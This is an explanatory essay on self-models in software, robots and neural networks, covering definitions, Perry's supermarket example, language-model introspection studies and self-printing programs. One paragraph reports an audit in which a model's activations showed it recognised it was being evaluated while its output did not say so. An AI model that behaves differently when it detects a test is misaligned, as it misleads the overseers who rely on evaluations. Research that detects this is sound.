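# Self-models in computational systems: how software, robots and neural networks represent their own parts and behaviour

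## Systems, models and two ways of representing

A self-model is a representation that a system holds of itself and uses. Some robots use a model of their own bodies to predict how they will move, and some server software uses a model of its own parts to decide how to distribute work. Researchers in software engineering, robotics and AI all work with the idea, but for a long time they took little notice of each other's fields. When the computer scientist Peter Lewis and colleagues surveyed work on "self-aware" technical systems in 2011, they found little contact between the literatures and assumptions that sometimes contradicted each other, as Lewis reports in *Self-aware Computing Systems*.

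Almost every program keeps some information about itself, and neither the size nor the accuracy of that information determines whether it is a model of the program. A laptop's battery reading is a single number, but the laptop acts on it by dimming the screen or shutting down. A web server's log may run to gigabytes and record everything the server has done, yet the server may never read it. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri's *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems* counts battery level and available memory among the "simple forms of awareness" that many systems already have, and keeps the phrase "full-fledged self-model" for something much richer.

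### A system and its parts

IBM's 2001 manifesto *autonomic computing* defines a system as a collection of computing resources that together perform a specific set of functions. By that definition, a chip, the server that contains it and the network that contains the server are all systems. What counts as the system "itself" therefore depends on where somebody draws the boundary. IBM conceded that the boundary had become hard to draw once machines began sharing storage and processing time over the Internet.

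A component is a distinguishable part of a system, such as a service, a sensor, a software tool or one layer of a neural network (a program that does arithmetic on large tables of numbers that training has adjusted). A component of one system is often a system itself.

Suppose an online shop has four components. A gateway receives every request from customers' browsers and passes it on. Search finds products, checkout handles purchases, and a database stores the records both need. The gateway receives 40 requests a second, of which 80% go to search and 20% to checkout. Each search makes 2 database queries and each checkout makes 5.

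That description covers both components and behaviour, which is what a system does over time, including its outputs, delays, errors and use of resources. Either can change without the other. The gateway might receive 3 requests a second on a quiet night, but the shop would still have the same four components. If an engineer replaced the database with a different product that answered the same queries at the same speed, a component would change but customers would notice no difference.

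The whole description also comes from outside the shop's software. An engineer could write it on a whiteboard without changing how the shop runs. The software itself may have no record of having a database or of how busy it is.

Runtime is the period while a program is running, as opposed to design time, when engineers decide what it will do. The shop's engineers could guess at design time that four requests in five would be searches, but they could confirm this only once real customers used the shop. Lewis makes the general point that when people poorly understand a complex system's environment, they can observe many of the qualities they care about only at runtime. A description that the engineers completed before launch may be wrong within hours of it. This is the practical reason for having the system itself keep an up-to-date description.

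Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined "model" in a 1965 conference paper, *Matter, Mind and Models*. An object A* is a model of an object A, to an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A that interest B. Minsky insisted on including the observer. Without B and what B wants to know, the definition is either circular or relies on vague talk of A's "essential features". For example, a map of an underground railway is an excellent model to a passenger who wants to know where to change trains, but a poor one to a surveyor who wants the distance between two stations. The words "to the extent that" make being a model a matter of degree.

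By this definition, the log is a good model of the server for an engineer, who can use it to answer questions about the server. It is not a model for the server itself, because the server does not use the log to answer such questions. A system has a self-model only if it is both A, the thing modelled, and B, the user of the model.

### Symbols, weights and averages

Minsky's definition doesn't restrict what A* is made of. In computing, A* can be built in two broad ways, which *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) distinguishes by whether the individual building blocks carry meaning.

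In a symbolic representation they do. Platzer's small example is an inference about the weather:

(rain → wet) ∧ ¬wet → ¬rain

The formula means that if rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining. "Rain" and "wet" each stand for something, and the arrow, the "and" sign and the "not" sign each have a fixed meaning. A reader who knows what the pieces mean can work out what the whole formula means, and can replace "wet" with "icy" and know what has changed.

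A sub-symbolic representation holds its content in numbers that need not stand one by one for anything a person could name. Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into rainy and dry. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers *x* and computes

*y* = *f*(*Ax* + *b*)

where *A* is a table of weights, *b* is a list of offsets and *f* is a fixed nonlinear function. The output *y* becomes the input of the next layer. Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the last layer gives the right label for most of the example photographs. The arithmetic is easy to follow. But pick one weight from the middle of the network, say 0.37, and ask what it means, and there is usually no answer. It contributes to a result that the network produces as a whole.

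The difference is clearest when a representation is wrong. Platzer imagines a set of training photographs in which all the rainy scenes were taken at night. The network may then learn to detect night instead of rain and still label every example correctly. If a programmer made the same mistake in a symbolic rule, the rule would read "night → rain" and would be easy to spot. In the network, the mistake is spread over thousands of weights, and people discover it when the network labels a dark, dry evening as rain.

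Statistical summaries fit neither description well. Suppose a haulage firm records how long its lorries take to reach a port and fits a bell curve to the times, with a mean of 42 minutes and a standard deviation of 6. Both parameters have names and clear meanings, so by Platzer's test they look like symbols. But the summary contains no statement about the roads, the junctions or the engines, and no rule combines 42 and 6 into an explanation of why Tuesday's lorry was late. Platzer meets the same difficulty with probabilistic reasoning, and classes it as symbolic when it takes the form of a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables and the dependencies between them. When it takes the form of numerical estimation from data, Platzer classes it as sub-symbolic.

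In a broad sense, "sub-symbolic" can cover statistical summaries as well as learned weights, because both hold information about a whole without describing its parts. This sense is convenient for discussing self-models, where a summary of behaviour contrasts sharply with a description of components. However, an average is far easier to interpret than a weight, so an argument that relies on sub-symbolic representations being opaque does not apply to averages.

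### From Minsky's machine to neural networks

Most of *Matter, Mind and Models*, which Minsky had been revising since about 1954, concerns self-models. A person M answers questions about the world by consulting an internal model of it. M is part of the world, so that model includes a model of M, which Minsky wrote as M\*. If someone asks M how tall he is, he can answer using M\*. If someone asks what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M\* itself, which requires a further model, M\*\*. Minsky used this to explain why people believe that mind and body are separate. Their self-models have two loosely connected parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals and social life, and when people describe their own nature they are describing that division. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be just as confused and stubborn about mind and free will, and concluded that the strength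 of a machine's conviction on such matters is evidence only about its self-model. The same applies to a chatbot's conviction about whether it is conscious. Minsky's later *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness* uses an imaginary woman named Joan to make the point. Joan's model of herself has a part for her body and a part for her mind, so she can say that she has a mind. She can say *where* it is only if the model also links "mind" to "head".

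IBM took up the subject for practical reasons. By 2001 some operating environments had more than 30 million lines of code, and the company expected the world to run out of people able to look after them. It proposed software that manages itself, much as the autonomic nervous system regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. The first of its eight requirements was that such a system must "know itself", which meant having detailed knowledge of its components, their current status, their ultimate capacity and their connections to other systems, as well as which resources it owns and which it can borrow or lend. On 27 and 28 April 2004, researchers met in Washington for a workshop on self-aware computer systems under DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lewis places it among perhaps the earliest explicit attempts to address self-awareness in computing. One of the systems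 discussed, KRAKEN, asked people questions and added the answers to a large knowledge base. Its early versions kept no record of why they were asking a particular question and could not recognise that their questions might annoy the user. To address this, its developers stored a formal record of the whole conversation, including the system's own questions, in a form that KRAKEN could reason about. Amir and colleagues described the field as being in the initial stages of understanding what self-awareness in a machine would mean.

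IBM and the builders of KRAKEN set out to design self-knowledge into their systems. With neural networks, researchers now ask whether some self-knowledge is already there. Language models learn by predicting text, and Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, points out that this training gives them no explicit feedback about their own internal workings. For example, many models route each word through a few of several hundred specialised sub-networks, known as experts. Such a model has had no occasion to learn which expert it used at layer 17 for the word "cat", although that information exists inside it. Even so, some results suggest that models learn something about their internal states. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, devised a test that adds the numerical pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity while the model is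 running, then checks whether the model mentions the concept. In one trial from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey injected "poetry", and the model described an intruding thought about "language itself, or perhaps poetry". By November 2026 the subject had reached general readers through Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much such results show. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reproduced the existing tests on a wide range of models and found that the evidence was "fairly messy" and that other explanations could account for much of what looks like self-knowledge.

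### Why interpretability needs an answer

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI systems, including what they have learned and why they behave as they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces one strand of it back to MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s. MYCIN used explicit rules, so when a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, it could display the rules it had applied. A language model has no such rules to display, but it can still produce a fluent explanation of any subject, including its own reasoning.

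If those explanations were reliable, they would be very useful, because anyone with a chat window could ask a model why it did something, without special tools or access to the weights. But models are trained on a great many human explanations, and Barez and colleagues warn that a model's account of itself may follow the pattern of those texts and have little to do with the computation that produced the answer. An account of this kind can look identical to one that draws on a self-model, meaning some representation the model holds of its own workings. Researchers can test for the difference by intervening. If a model reports that a certain internal feature led to its answer, they can remove the feature and see whether the answer changes. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) look for the mechanisms behind the reports in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. In three open models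 they found small groups of attention heads (units that move information from one position in a text to another) that influence whether the model reports a change to its own internal state, and one or two more that help select the position it names.

Safety is another reason. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into ordinary sentences. They used it to audit Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the translated activations indicated that the model had represented its situation as an evaluation, although its written output did not mention this. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised that it is being tested.

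Whether "this is an evaluation" counts as part of a self-model depends on the definition. It describes the model's situation and none of its components, though Amir and colleagues list "current situation" among the things a full self-model would represent. No one wrote it down as a symbol, and the auditors needed a second, specially trained network to put it into words. A definition that accepts only readable statements would exclude it, along with everything else a network might represent about itself in its activations. If any information about the system counts, then the laptop's battery gauge is also a self-model, and finding one inside a neural network would not be a discovery.

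## What makes a representation a self-model

The battery gauge counts as a self-model, though about the smallest possible. Six conditions help decide whether a representation is a self-model: it is about the system, the system holds it, the system uses it, it can be wrong in a way that matters, something keeps it up to date, and the system registers, in some sense, that the thing represented is itself. The first four are enough for a minimal self-model, provided "uses" is defined fairly narrowly. The last two come in degrees and are better treated as marks of richer self-models.

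### Target, possession and use

The target of a self-model, or what it represents, must be the system itself or part of it. A weather forecast stored on a phone is not part of the phone's self-model, because its target is the weather. The part represented can be as small as one sensor. Requiring a self-model to cover the whole system would be unreasonable, because a theorem in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) shows that no component of a system can hold a complete representation of the whole.

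What a representation is about depends on what the system does with it as well as on what caused it. Suppose the gateway in the online shop keeps a running average of how long customers wait for a page. The average rises when the database slows down, but also when many customers have poor mobile connections. If the shop's software responds by adding database capacity, it is using the average as information about its own parts, and that information will be wrong on a day of bad mobile reception. If it responds by sending smaller images, it is using the average as information about the customers' connections.

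The system also has to hold the representation itself. An engineer's whiteboard diagram of a system is therefore not a self-model, and neither is the output of most tools people use to explain neural networks. LIME and SHAP, for example, approximate a network with something easier to interpret, such as a decision tree, but the network never receives that approximation. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, allow that using such methods may be a form of reflection, but typically one carried out by other people rather than by the system.

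A system holds a representation if it can consult that representation while running, without a person fetching anything, so access matters more than location. A program can hold a description stored in a configuration database in another building, provided it can query the database, but it does not hold a description of itself that sits on its own disk in a folder it has no permission to open.

As Minsky's definition implies, the system must also use the representation, and this condition matters most. A system uses a representation when the representation's content affects what the system does. An engineer can test this by changing the content and leaving everything else alone. Lewis and Sarkadi's example of a "trivial" self-model is a value in a smartphone that records whether there is moisture in the charging port. If someone sets that value to "wet" on a dry phone and the phone stops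 charging, the phone uses it. A representation can also affect a system without the system using it. For example, a log that nobody reads may grow until it fills the disk and crashes the server, but a log of the same size full of random characters would have the same effect.

A system can use a description of itself to predict what would happen under a heavier load or to answer a question, as well as to guide physical action. A robot that consulted a description of its body only to answer visitors' questions about its reach would still be using the description.

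### Error and upkeep

The number in a chip's temperature register represents the chip's temperature, while the temperature itself affects how the chip behaves but doesn't represent anything. The register can read 60°C when the chip is at 90°C, in which case the fan runs too slowly and the chip overheats. The possibility of error separates a representation of a state from the state itself, and the consequences of error show that the system relies on the representation.

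The possibility of error also distinguishes representing a goal from having one. A thermostat's setting is its target temperature, so the two cannot differ. A remote display shows a separate record of that setting, which could be wrong by five degrees.

It seems enough for a self-model that its errors have effects, whether or not the system can trace them. Requiring the system to find its own errors would be too strict. *Principled Limitations* concludes that systems cannot, in general, test their own self-models empirically, though particular checks may still be possible. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, suggest that a robot could compare an arm's position according to its joint sensors with the position in its camera image, and take a mismatch as a sign that something is wrong. But the robot could not tell from the mismatch alone whether the sensors or the camera were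 at fault, and if both were wrong in the same direction there would be no mismatch.

Whether a self-model has to be kept current is more debatable. Bellman, Landauer and colleagues (2017), in *Self-modeling and self-awareness*, argue that a system in a changing environment must update its models, and occasionally change them dramatically, to keep up with it. This is good engineering advice, but it works less well as part of a definition. Suppose a factory robot plans every movement using the lengths of its arm segments, which a technician measured once before delivery. The software never updates these lengths, and it doesn't need to, because they don't change. If someone later fits a longer gripper, the robot will start knocking things over. The natural explanation is that the robot has a self-model that is now wrong, but a definition that required updating would rule this explanation out.

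Staleness is one kind of error, so a stale self-model is usually a bad one, but it is still a self-model. Lewis and Sarkadi's ranking of reflective agents fits this view. An agent at their lowest tier already has a model of itself, which it uses to predict the consequences of an action it is considering, and it can block the action if they are bad. Agents can learn new models only from the second tier up. Lewis and Sarkadi describe a similar step in the smartphone, which may go beyond its moisture flag and learn a model of its own typical charging behaviour, adapting it as the battery degrades.

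### The shopper with the torn sack

The last condition comes from philosophy. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip round the counter, and eventually Perry realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

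From the start, Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. The belief was true, and it was about Perry, but it gave him no reason to look in his own cart. He stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

Perry argues that no description of him can replace the "I" here. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". "The only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi" has the same problem, and it might not even be true of him. If he had forgotten that he had shaved that morning and gone to the A&P instead, the description would not fit him, but he would still be right that he was making a mess. Adding more facts doesn't help either, since two lost campers can agree on every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about where they are.

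Software can get into the same position. Suppose twenty identical copies of the shop's search service read the same status table, which shows that copy 7 is running out of memory. Every copy has this information, but only copy 7 should restart, so it needs a way to identify row 7 as its own.

Anderson and Perlis show that a symbol meaning "I" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-model. In their example, a robot called JP-B4 is leaking oil. Its knowledge base contains two rules: anything leaking oil needs repair, and anything that needs repair and isn't at the repair shop must get there. The routine for getting things there is to find the object, grab it and tow it. Given the statement "I am leaking oil", the robot looks for an object called "I" and most likely reports that it cannot find one.

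Suppose instead that the routine has a special case that makes the robot drive to the repair shop if the name is "JP-B4". The statement "JP-B4 is leaking oil" now produces the right behaviour without using "I". Anderson and Perlis then add a language module that translates "JP-B4" into "I" whenever the robot speaks. The robot uses the word faultlessly in conversation, but the word plays no part in sending it for repair. A chatbot's fluent use of "I" is therefore weak evidence that any of its information about itself is connected to its behaviour in the right way.

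Under their definition, a symbol is self-representing if the system uses it to represent something, it represents that system, and any action the system directs at what the symbol represents ends up directed at the system itself. "The only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry but fails the third, because an intention to stop that philosopher would not have made Perry stop.

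In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry says that many readers took him to be arguing for an inner "I" in a language of thought, which he never claimed. A man in a bar who sees a waiter put down a full mug learns about the waiter and the mug. He also learns that there is a beer in front of *him* and reaches for it, though nothing in what he sees has to stand for him. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, which sides with Perry, quotes Cappelen and Dever's 2013 claim that the whole topic of essential indexicals is "an illusion". For self-models, that dispute matters less than how the information is connected to the system's actions.

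A designer can build the connection without solving any puzzle about selfhood. A joint-angle sensor measures only the joints of the robot that contains it, so its readings can go straight into the knowledge base under "JP-B4". A camera is harder to connect because it shows many objects. Anderson and Perlis propose putting the robot at the origin of its own coordinate system and adding a rule that whatever object contains the origin is JP-B4. If the camera can move relative to the body, the robot also needs joint sensors to work out where the origin is. In both cases, identifying which information is about the robot is part of how its sensors work, so the robot doesn't examine an object and judge that it is looking at itself.

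This suggests splitting the condition in two. Every self-model needs the practical connection, and the easiest way to require it is to include it in the definition of use. The information has to guide what the system does with itself, or what it predicts or reports about itself. Perry used his belief about the shopper with the torn sack to chase someone, so by this standard the belief was not yet part of a self-model, even though it was about him. The phone's moisture flag does have the connection, because it switches off one of the phone's own circuits.

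The phone has no way of telling itself apart from other phones, and it doesn't need one, because it receives no information about other phones' charging ports. A system needs an explicit marker for itself once information about itself and about others arrives in the same form. Anderson and Perlis imagine a team of rescue robots with access to each other's perceptions and knowledge. One must run from an approaching train, and another must keep still to avoid a prowling tiger. If they pool these facts without recording which robot each one is about, the first may keep still and the second may run. Amir and colleagues describe CASSIE, an agent with a natural-language interface that had such a marker. Its logical language included a term for CASSIE alongside terms for other people.

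### Seven hard cases

The table applies the conditions to seven cases. "Used on itself" means use in the narrow sense. The last two conditions affect the verdict only where noted in the entry.

| Case | About the system? | Held by it? | Used on itself? | Errors matter? | Kept up to date? | Tells itself from others? | Self-model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's flag for moisture in its charging port | Yes, one port | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a minimal one |
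| Thermostat's temperature reading | No, about the room | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the system is the whole heated house |
| Log nobody reads | Yes | Yes, if the program can open it | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Source code on disk | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Only if it matches the running version | No | No, unless the program consults it |
| Engineers' dashboard | Yes | No | No, engineers use it | Yes, through the engineers | Yes | No | No |
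| Published description in a language model's training data | Sometimes; it may describe an earlier model | Yes, if training retains it | Only if the model applies it to itself | Yes, if applied | Rarely | This decides the case | Depends on the model |
| Network's own weights | They are part of the system | Yes | They run it | Not as errors of description | Not applicable | No | No, though they may encode one |

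If the moisture flag counts as a self-model, then "this system has a self-model" is a weak claim. Lewis and Sarkadi accept this when they call such cases trivial. Any higher threshold would be hard to place, because a system could have one flag, ten flags or a table of component states, with no obvious point at which a self-model begins. Asking what a given self-model represents and what the system can do with it is more informative. For example, it would be worth knowing that a neural network represents its own reliability and checks that representation before answering.

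Whether a thermostat's reading counts as a self-model depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness* (Schubert, 2005) mentions thermostats and operating systems as examples of self-monitoring without a self-model that feeds into general reasoning. A thermostat on a wall measures the air, which is not part of the thermostat. But if the system is the house, including its boiler and rooms, the same reading describes part of the system, and the boiler acts on it. The boundary also matters for the dashboard. The shop's software has no access to it, but the company that runs the shop includes the engineers and uses the dashboard to manage itself.

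Source code is an awkward case because it seems to describe a program completely, yet the program may run without using that description. In many languages, a compiler translates the source into a separate file that the machine runs. Deleting the source afterwards does not affect the running program, and neither does editing it without recompiling, although the edit makes the source an inaccurate description. A program that opened its own source to find out what it does with an empty basket would be using it as a self-model. In other languages, programs run more or less directly from their source, so the text does affect behaviour, but as instructions. Instructions can be bad, but they cannot be wrong about what the program will do in the way a description can.

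A published description of a model raises the same problem as Perry's supermarket example. Suppose a company releases a document stating that its model, X, cannot open web pages, and the document ends up in X's training data. X may then answer "Can X open web pages?" correctly but still offer to open a web page when a user asks it to, because nothing connects the fact about X to its own behaviour. An instruction telling the model that it is X would supply the same kind of link as "I am John Perry", though the model might still fail to use it. Any description in the training data must also have been written before training ended, so it describes a predecessor or a plan, and the finished model may differ from both.

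A network's weights are not a self-model, for much the same reason that directly executed source code is not. They produce the network's behaviour, so they cannot misdescribe it. A representation encoded by the weights could misdescribe it. For example, a network might compute an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and that estimate could be too high. Lewis and Sarkadi wrote in 2023 that the architecture of feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction, has no capability for reflection. By reflection they meant a separate process that builds models of the system and reasons with them. A network without that process could still compute and use an estimate of its own reliability, which is all the minimal notion requires.

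### What published definitions ask for

Most published definitions require considerably more than this, and they differ in what they add. In January 2015, researchers from software engineering, autonomic computing and neighbouring fields met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, and revised their definition within a week. The seminar's page, *Model-driven Algorithms and Architectures for Self-Aware Computing Systems* (2015), gives both their original definition and the one a working group produced.

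Under the first definition, a self-aware computing system has three properties or can acquire them while running. It is self-reflective, meaning it is aware of its software architecture, hardware, execution environment and operational goals. It is self-predictive, meaning it can predict the effects of a change in workload or of an adaptation such as adding a server. It is also self-adaptive, meaning it adjusts in advance so that it continues to meet its goals. All three properties are required, but each can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

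The organisers had in mind a system that updates its models from monitoring data and uses them to detect or predict a problem. The system then drafts a plan and uses the same models to predict the plan's effects, repeating these two steps until it finds an adequate plan to apply to the real system.

The working group's definition requires systems to continually learn models of themselves and their environment, and to reason with those models to act in line with higher-level goals. It lists structure, design, state, possible actions and behaviour only as examples of what the models may capture. Its examples of acting are explaining, reporting, suggesting and self-adaptation.

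Dagstuhl calls the second definition broader, and in most respects it is. Suppose the online shop's software has learned from experience that waiting times climb steeply above 60 requests a second. It keeps revising that figure and warns the engineers when it forecasts a busier evening, but it has no record of having a database. The software fails the first definition because it doesn't know its own architecture and leaves the adapting to people, but it meets the second. The second definition is narrower in one way, because it requires learning. If engineers wrote a full description of the shop's architecture, hardware and goals, and the software used it to predict load and add servers, the software could meet the first definition without learning anything, but it would fail the second. The factory robot with its fixed arm lengths would fail both.

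In *System Development at Run Time*, Landauer and Bellman set conditions only on how a system uses models of its own behaviour. A system is self-aware if it can use such models, self-adaptive if it can also use them to change its behaviour, and self-modelling if it also generates its behaviour by interpreting them. The shop's software would be self-aware if it forecast its own delays, and self-adaptive if it used the forecast to move work between servers. To be self-modelling, it would have to run by reading a description of how it handles requests, so that editing the description changed the handling.

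Landauer and Bellman built such systems with a method they call Wrappings. A program in this style poses a problem instead of calling a routine by name, and a knowledge base lists which routines can address that problem in which circumstances. Another program reads the knowledge base and picks a routine. This selecting program is also an entry in the knowledge base, and each step of selection is another posed problem, so the system can replace its own method of choosing. Landauer and Bellman want this because they regard ordinary architectural models as scaffolding, which engineers use to put a system together and then discard or set aside until something needs changing. They write that in Wrappings "the model is the system", whereas other designs keep a model consistent with the running system through a causal connection, meaning a flow of information between the two.

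If the model generates the behaviour, it can hardly be wrong about which steps the system takes, but it can be wrong about how well they work. For example, an entry in the knowledge base may list a routine as suitable for a problem that the routine then fails to solve. Landauer (2024), in *Autonomous Computational Partners*, describes a process for catching such cases, which traces poor behaviour to particular models and determines which ones need adjusting. Because a Wrappings system examines and revises its models as well as executing them, they qualify as self-models, unlike ordinary source code.

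The vocabulary has changed over time. *Self-Aware Systems NEED Models at Run-Time* (Landauer, 2016) uses "self-aware" to include "self-adaptive", so "self-adaptive" is no longer a separate, lowest level. Bellman and colleagues later distinguished strong from weak self-modelling. The earlier requirement that a system run on its own models is a natural fit for the strong kind. The weak kind would then cover systems that consult models of themselves but run on something else. Most self-models that people build or look for, including robots' models of their bodies, are consulted in this way.

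Schubert's "explicit self-awareness" requires general powers of reasoning and planning, and a self-model of human-like scope that covers the agent's body, history, situation, abilities, goals and knowledge. To count as explicit, this self-knowledge must be in a form that is easy to examine and interpret. The agent must also be able to display it, preferably in ordinary language, and reason with it as it does with everything else it knows.

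Schubert gives an example of a robot that combines knowledge of itself with other knowledge. A household robot tells its owner that there were no phone calls while she was out, although it has no stored fact to that effect. It reasons that if it is awake and near a phone that rings, it hears the ringing, and that it remembers such events for days. Its records show that it was awake and near the phone all afternoon, and it remembers no call, so it concludes that there was none. A crude program would draw the same conclusion just from finding no record of a call, even if the robot had spent the afternoon out of earshot. The robot's argument uses facts about phones together with facts about its own hearing, memory and whereabouts, so it requires a self-model that the robot can combine with the rest of its knowledge.

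Requiring a self-model to have a readable form excludes anything a neural network has learned about itself and stored in its weights, however well the network uses it. Schubert presents the requirement as a commitment to one approach, chosen partly because it makes systems easier to understand and modify, and classes self-monitoring as a weaker notion. The approach is a reasonable choice of what to build, but that doesn't settle whether a self-model must be readable by definition.

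In *Towards a Formal Model of Recursive Self-Reflection*, Jantsch (2019) complains that researchers use "self-awareness" in many senses and disagree about what it includes. Jantsch then sketches a formal model of a system as a network of units, called actors, that pass data to one another and can create new actors as they run. To examine one of its parts, the system creates actors that build an abstraction of the part, simulate it and assess it. The system can examine any part of itself this way, including the examination process, and only its resources limit how many times it can repeat the step. In Minsky's account, a person needs a model M\*\* to answer questions about the model M\*, and Jantsch's scheme lets a machine build the equivalent on demand. This is by far the strongest requirement that any of these definitions places on what a system can examine. The phone's moisture flag, for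 example, has a single target and cannot be redirected to another.

### Self-awareness, introspection and consciousness

Nearly all of these are definitions of self-awareness, and some writers do not distinguish that from having a self-model. Prescott's encyclopedia entry *Robot Self* gives "robot self model" and "robot self-awareness" as synonyms. The distinction is useful because a system can have a self-model with very little self-awareness. Amir and colleagues borrow an example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which a fish that is not swimming cannot review how it has been swimming in order to do better next time. A swimming robot that was self-aware in their sense could do this. The fish may well still have an implicit self-model, one that shapes its movements but that it cannot look up or state.

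Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, define awareness as a functional capacity to represent and reason about one's own states and abilities as well as one's surroundings. They give the example of a self-driving car that falls short of this definition. One of its subsystems monitors the car's operating parameters and reports errors, but cannot use its own evaluation to change how the car drives. They call this monitoring passive. The car still has a self-model by the minimal standard, because it uses its readings of those parameters to report on itself, but it doesn't reason about them.

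Introspection is a way of getting information about one's own mental or internal states. Perry (2022) separates it from interoception, which informs an animal about its body, and both differ from observing oneself from outside. A self-model can draw on any of these sources or on none, as with the factory robot, whose arm lengths were measured by a technician. A language model might learn that it is bad at long multiplication by reading about similar models, by seeing its wrong answers, or by detecting something in its own processing. Only the last would be introspection, but the model's statement could be word for word the same in all three cases. Tests of introspection therefore have to establish where a report came from as well as whether it is true.

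Whether a system with a self-model is conscious is a separate question. Li and colleagues write that having a computational self-model is not the same as having the subjective self-awareness that humans have. Anderson and Perlis make a similar point about their robot, for which the problem of connecting information to the right symbol arises whether or not the states involved are conscious. They expect their solution to explain little about why experience exists, although the same structures may help determine what self-awareness is like in beings that have it.

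Bennett, in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, links the two more closely, arguing that human-like consciousness requires a hierarchy of selves. The lowest self distinguishes what the system did from what it merely observed, which is close to the sorting that JP-B4's sensors perform. A higher self models the listener. If Bennett is right, a system without these selves cannot have human-like consciousness, but it would not follow that a system with a self-model is conscious. For example, a phone that can detect water in its charging port has nothing like the hierarchy Bennett describes.

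## Whether a system can hold a complete model of itself

The phone's moisture flag and the factory robot's arm lengths leave out almost everything about the systems that hold them. It may seem that a better self-model would leave out less, and that a perfect one would leave out nothing. A familiar argument concludes that no finite system can have a perfect one:

1. A complete self-model represents every part of the system.
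2. The self-model is itself a part of the system.
3. A complete self-model therefore contains a complete model of itself, which contains another, and so on without end.
4. Each of these models takes up storage of its own.
5. A finite system has finite storage, so it cannot hold a complete self-model.

This would be a problem for self-models in general only if every self-model had to be complete. Suppose the online shop's software keeps a table of its own parts, with a row each for the gateway, search, checkout and the database. The table is also a part, so the engineers add a fifth row that reads "component table, five rows". That row doesn't contain a smaller table, and the software doesn't need one for anything it does. Minsky's regress of models stops in the same way, because a person needs the further model M\*\* only when somebody asks about M\*.

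The argument also fails for some models that leave nothing out. It assumes that a model inside a model needs its own storage. This is false for a program's text, because a program can store one description and use it twice.

### A program that prints its own text

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without opening the file that contains it. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give an example in two lines of the programming language Python:

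```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The obvious way to write such a program is to put its whole text in quotation marks after the word "print". That cannot work, because the text would have to include the quotation, and a quotation inside that. The two-line program avoids the problem as follows:

1. The first line stores a string of 18 characters under the name *s*. The string is a template for the whole program, with a gap, written `%r`, where the string itself should go. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.
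2. The second line evaluates `s%s`, which tells Python to fill the gap in *s* with *s*.
3. The code `%r` inserts the string as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and the line break written as `\n`. This reproduces the first line of the program.
4. The rest of the template supplies the second line, with `%%` turned into `%`.
5. The program prints the result, which is 36 characters long and matches its source exactly.

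The string is half as long as the program it describes. It can be this short because it contains a gap instead of a copy of itself, and the program fills the gap with a string it already has.

*Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) divides a self-printing program into two halves that in effect print each other: Alice, the line that supplies a string, and Bob, the line that uses it. Alice can contain Bob's text, but Bob can't also contain Alice's, or each would have to include the other. Bob computes Alice's text from the string that Alice supplies. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) compares this arrangement to the two strands of DNA, each of which can be used to produce the other. The mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar design in the 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build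 a copy of itself. He concluded that it needs both a working part and a tape that holds its description, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

A program can do more with its text than print it. If a programmer changes the second line to `print(len(s%s))` and makes the matching change inside the string, the program prints 46, its own length in characters. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. In the words of *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), "We can always write a program in terms of its own source."

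*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) presents the theorem as a way of transforming programs. Take any program *p* that expects two inputs, *q* and *d*. There is then a program *p*\* that expects only *d* and satisfies

*p*\*(*d*) = *p*(*p*\*, *d*)

The program *p*\* behaves as *p* would if *p* received the text of *p*\* as its first input, *q*. If *p* outputs *q*, then *p*\* is a quine. If *p* checks whether *q* is identical to its second input, *d*, then *p*\* recognises its own text.

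Neural networks have more trouble describing themselves. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so a network that ends in such a layer cannot output all its weights at once. Chang and Lipson avoided this problem by training a network to output one weight at a time. The input specifies a position in the network, and the output should be the weight at that position. Their network had 20,100 trainable weights. Its average error was 0.067 before training and 0.040 after the most successful standard training run, so it was still far from an exact copy. A network whose weights are all zero would describe itself perfectly, but only because it always outputs zero. When they trained another version to recognise handwritten digits as well, training favoured digit recognition over self-description.

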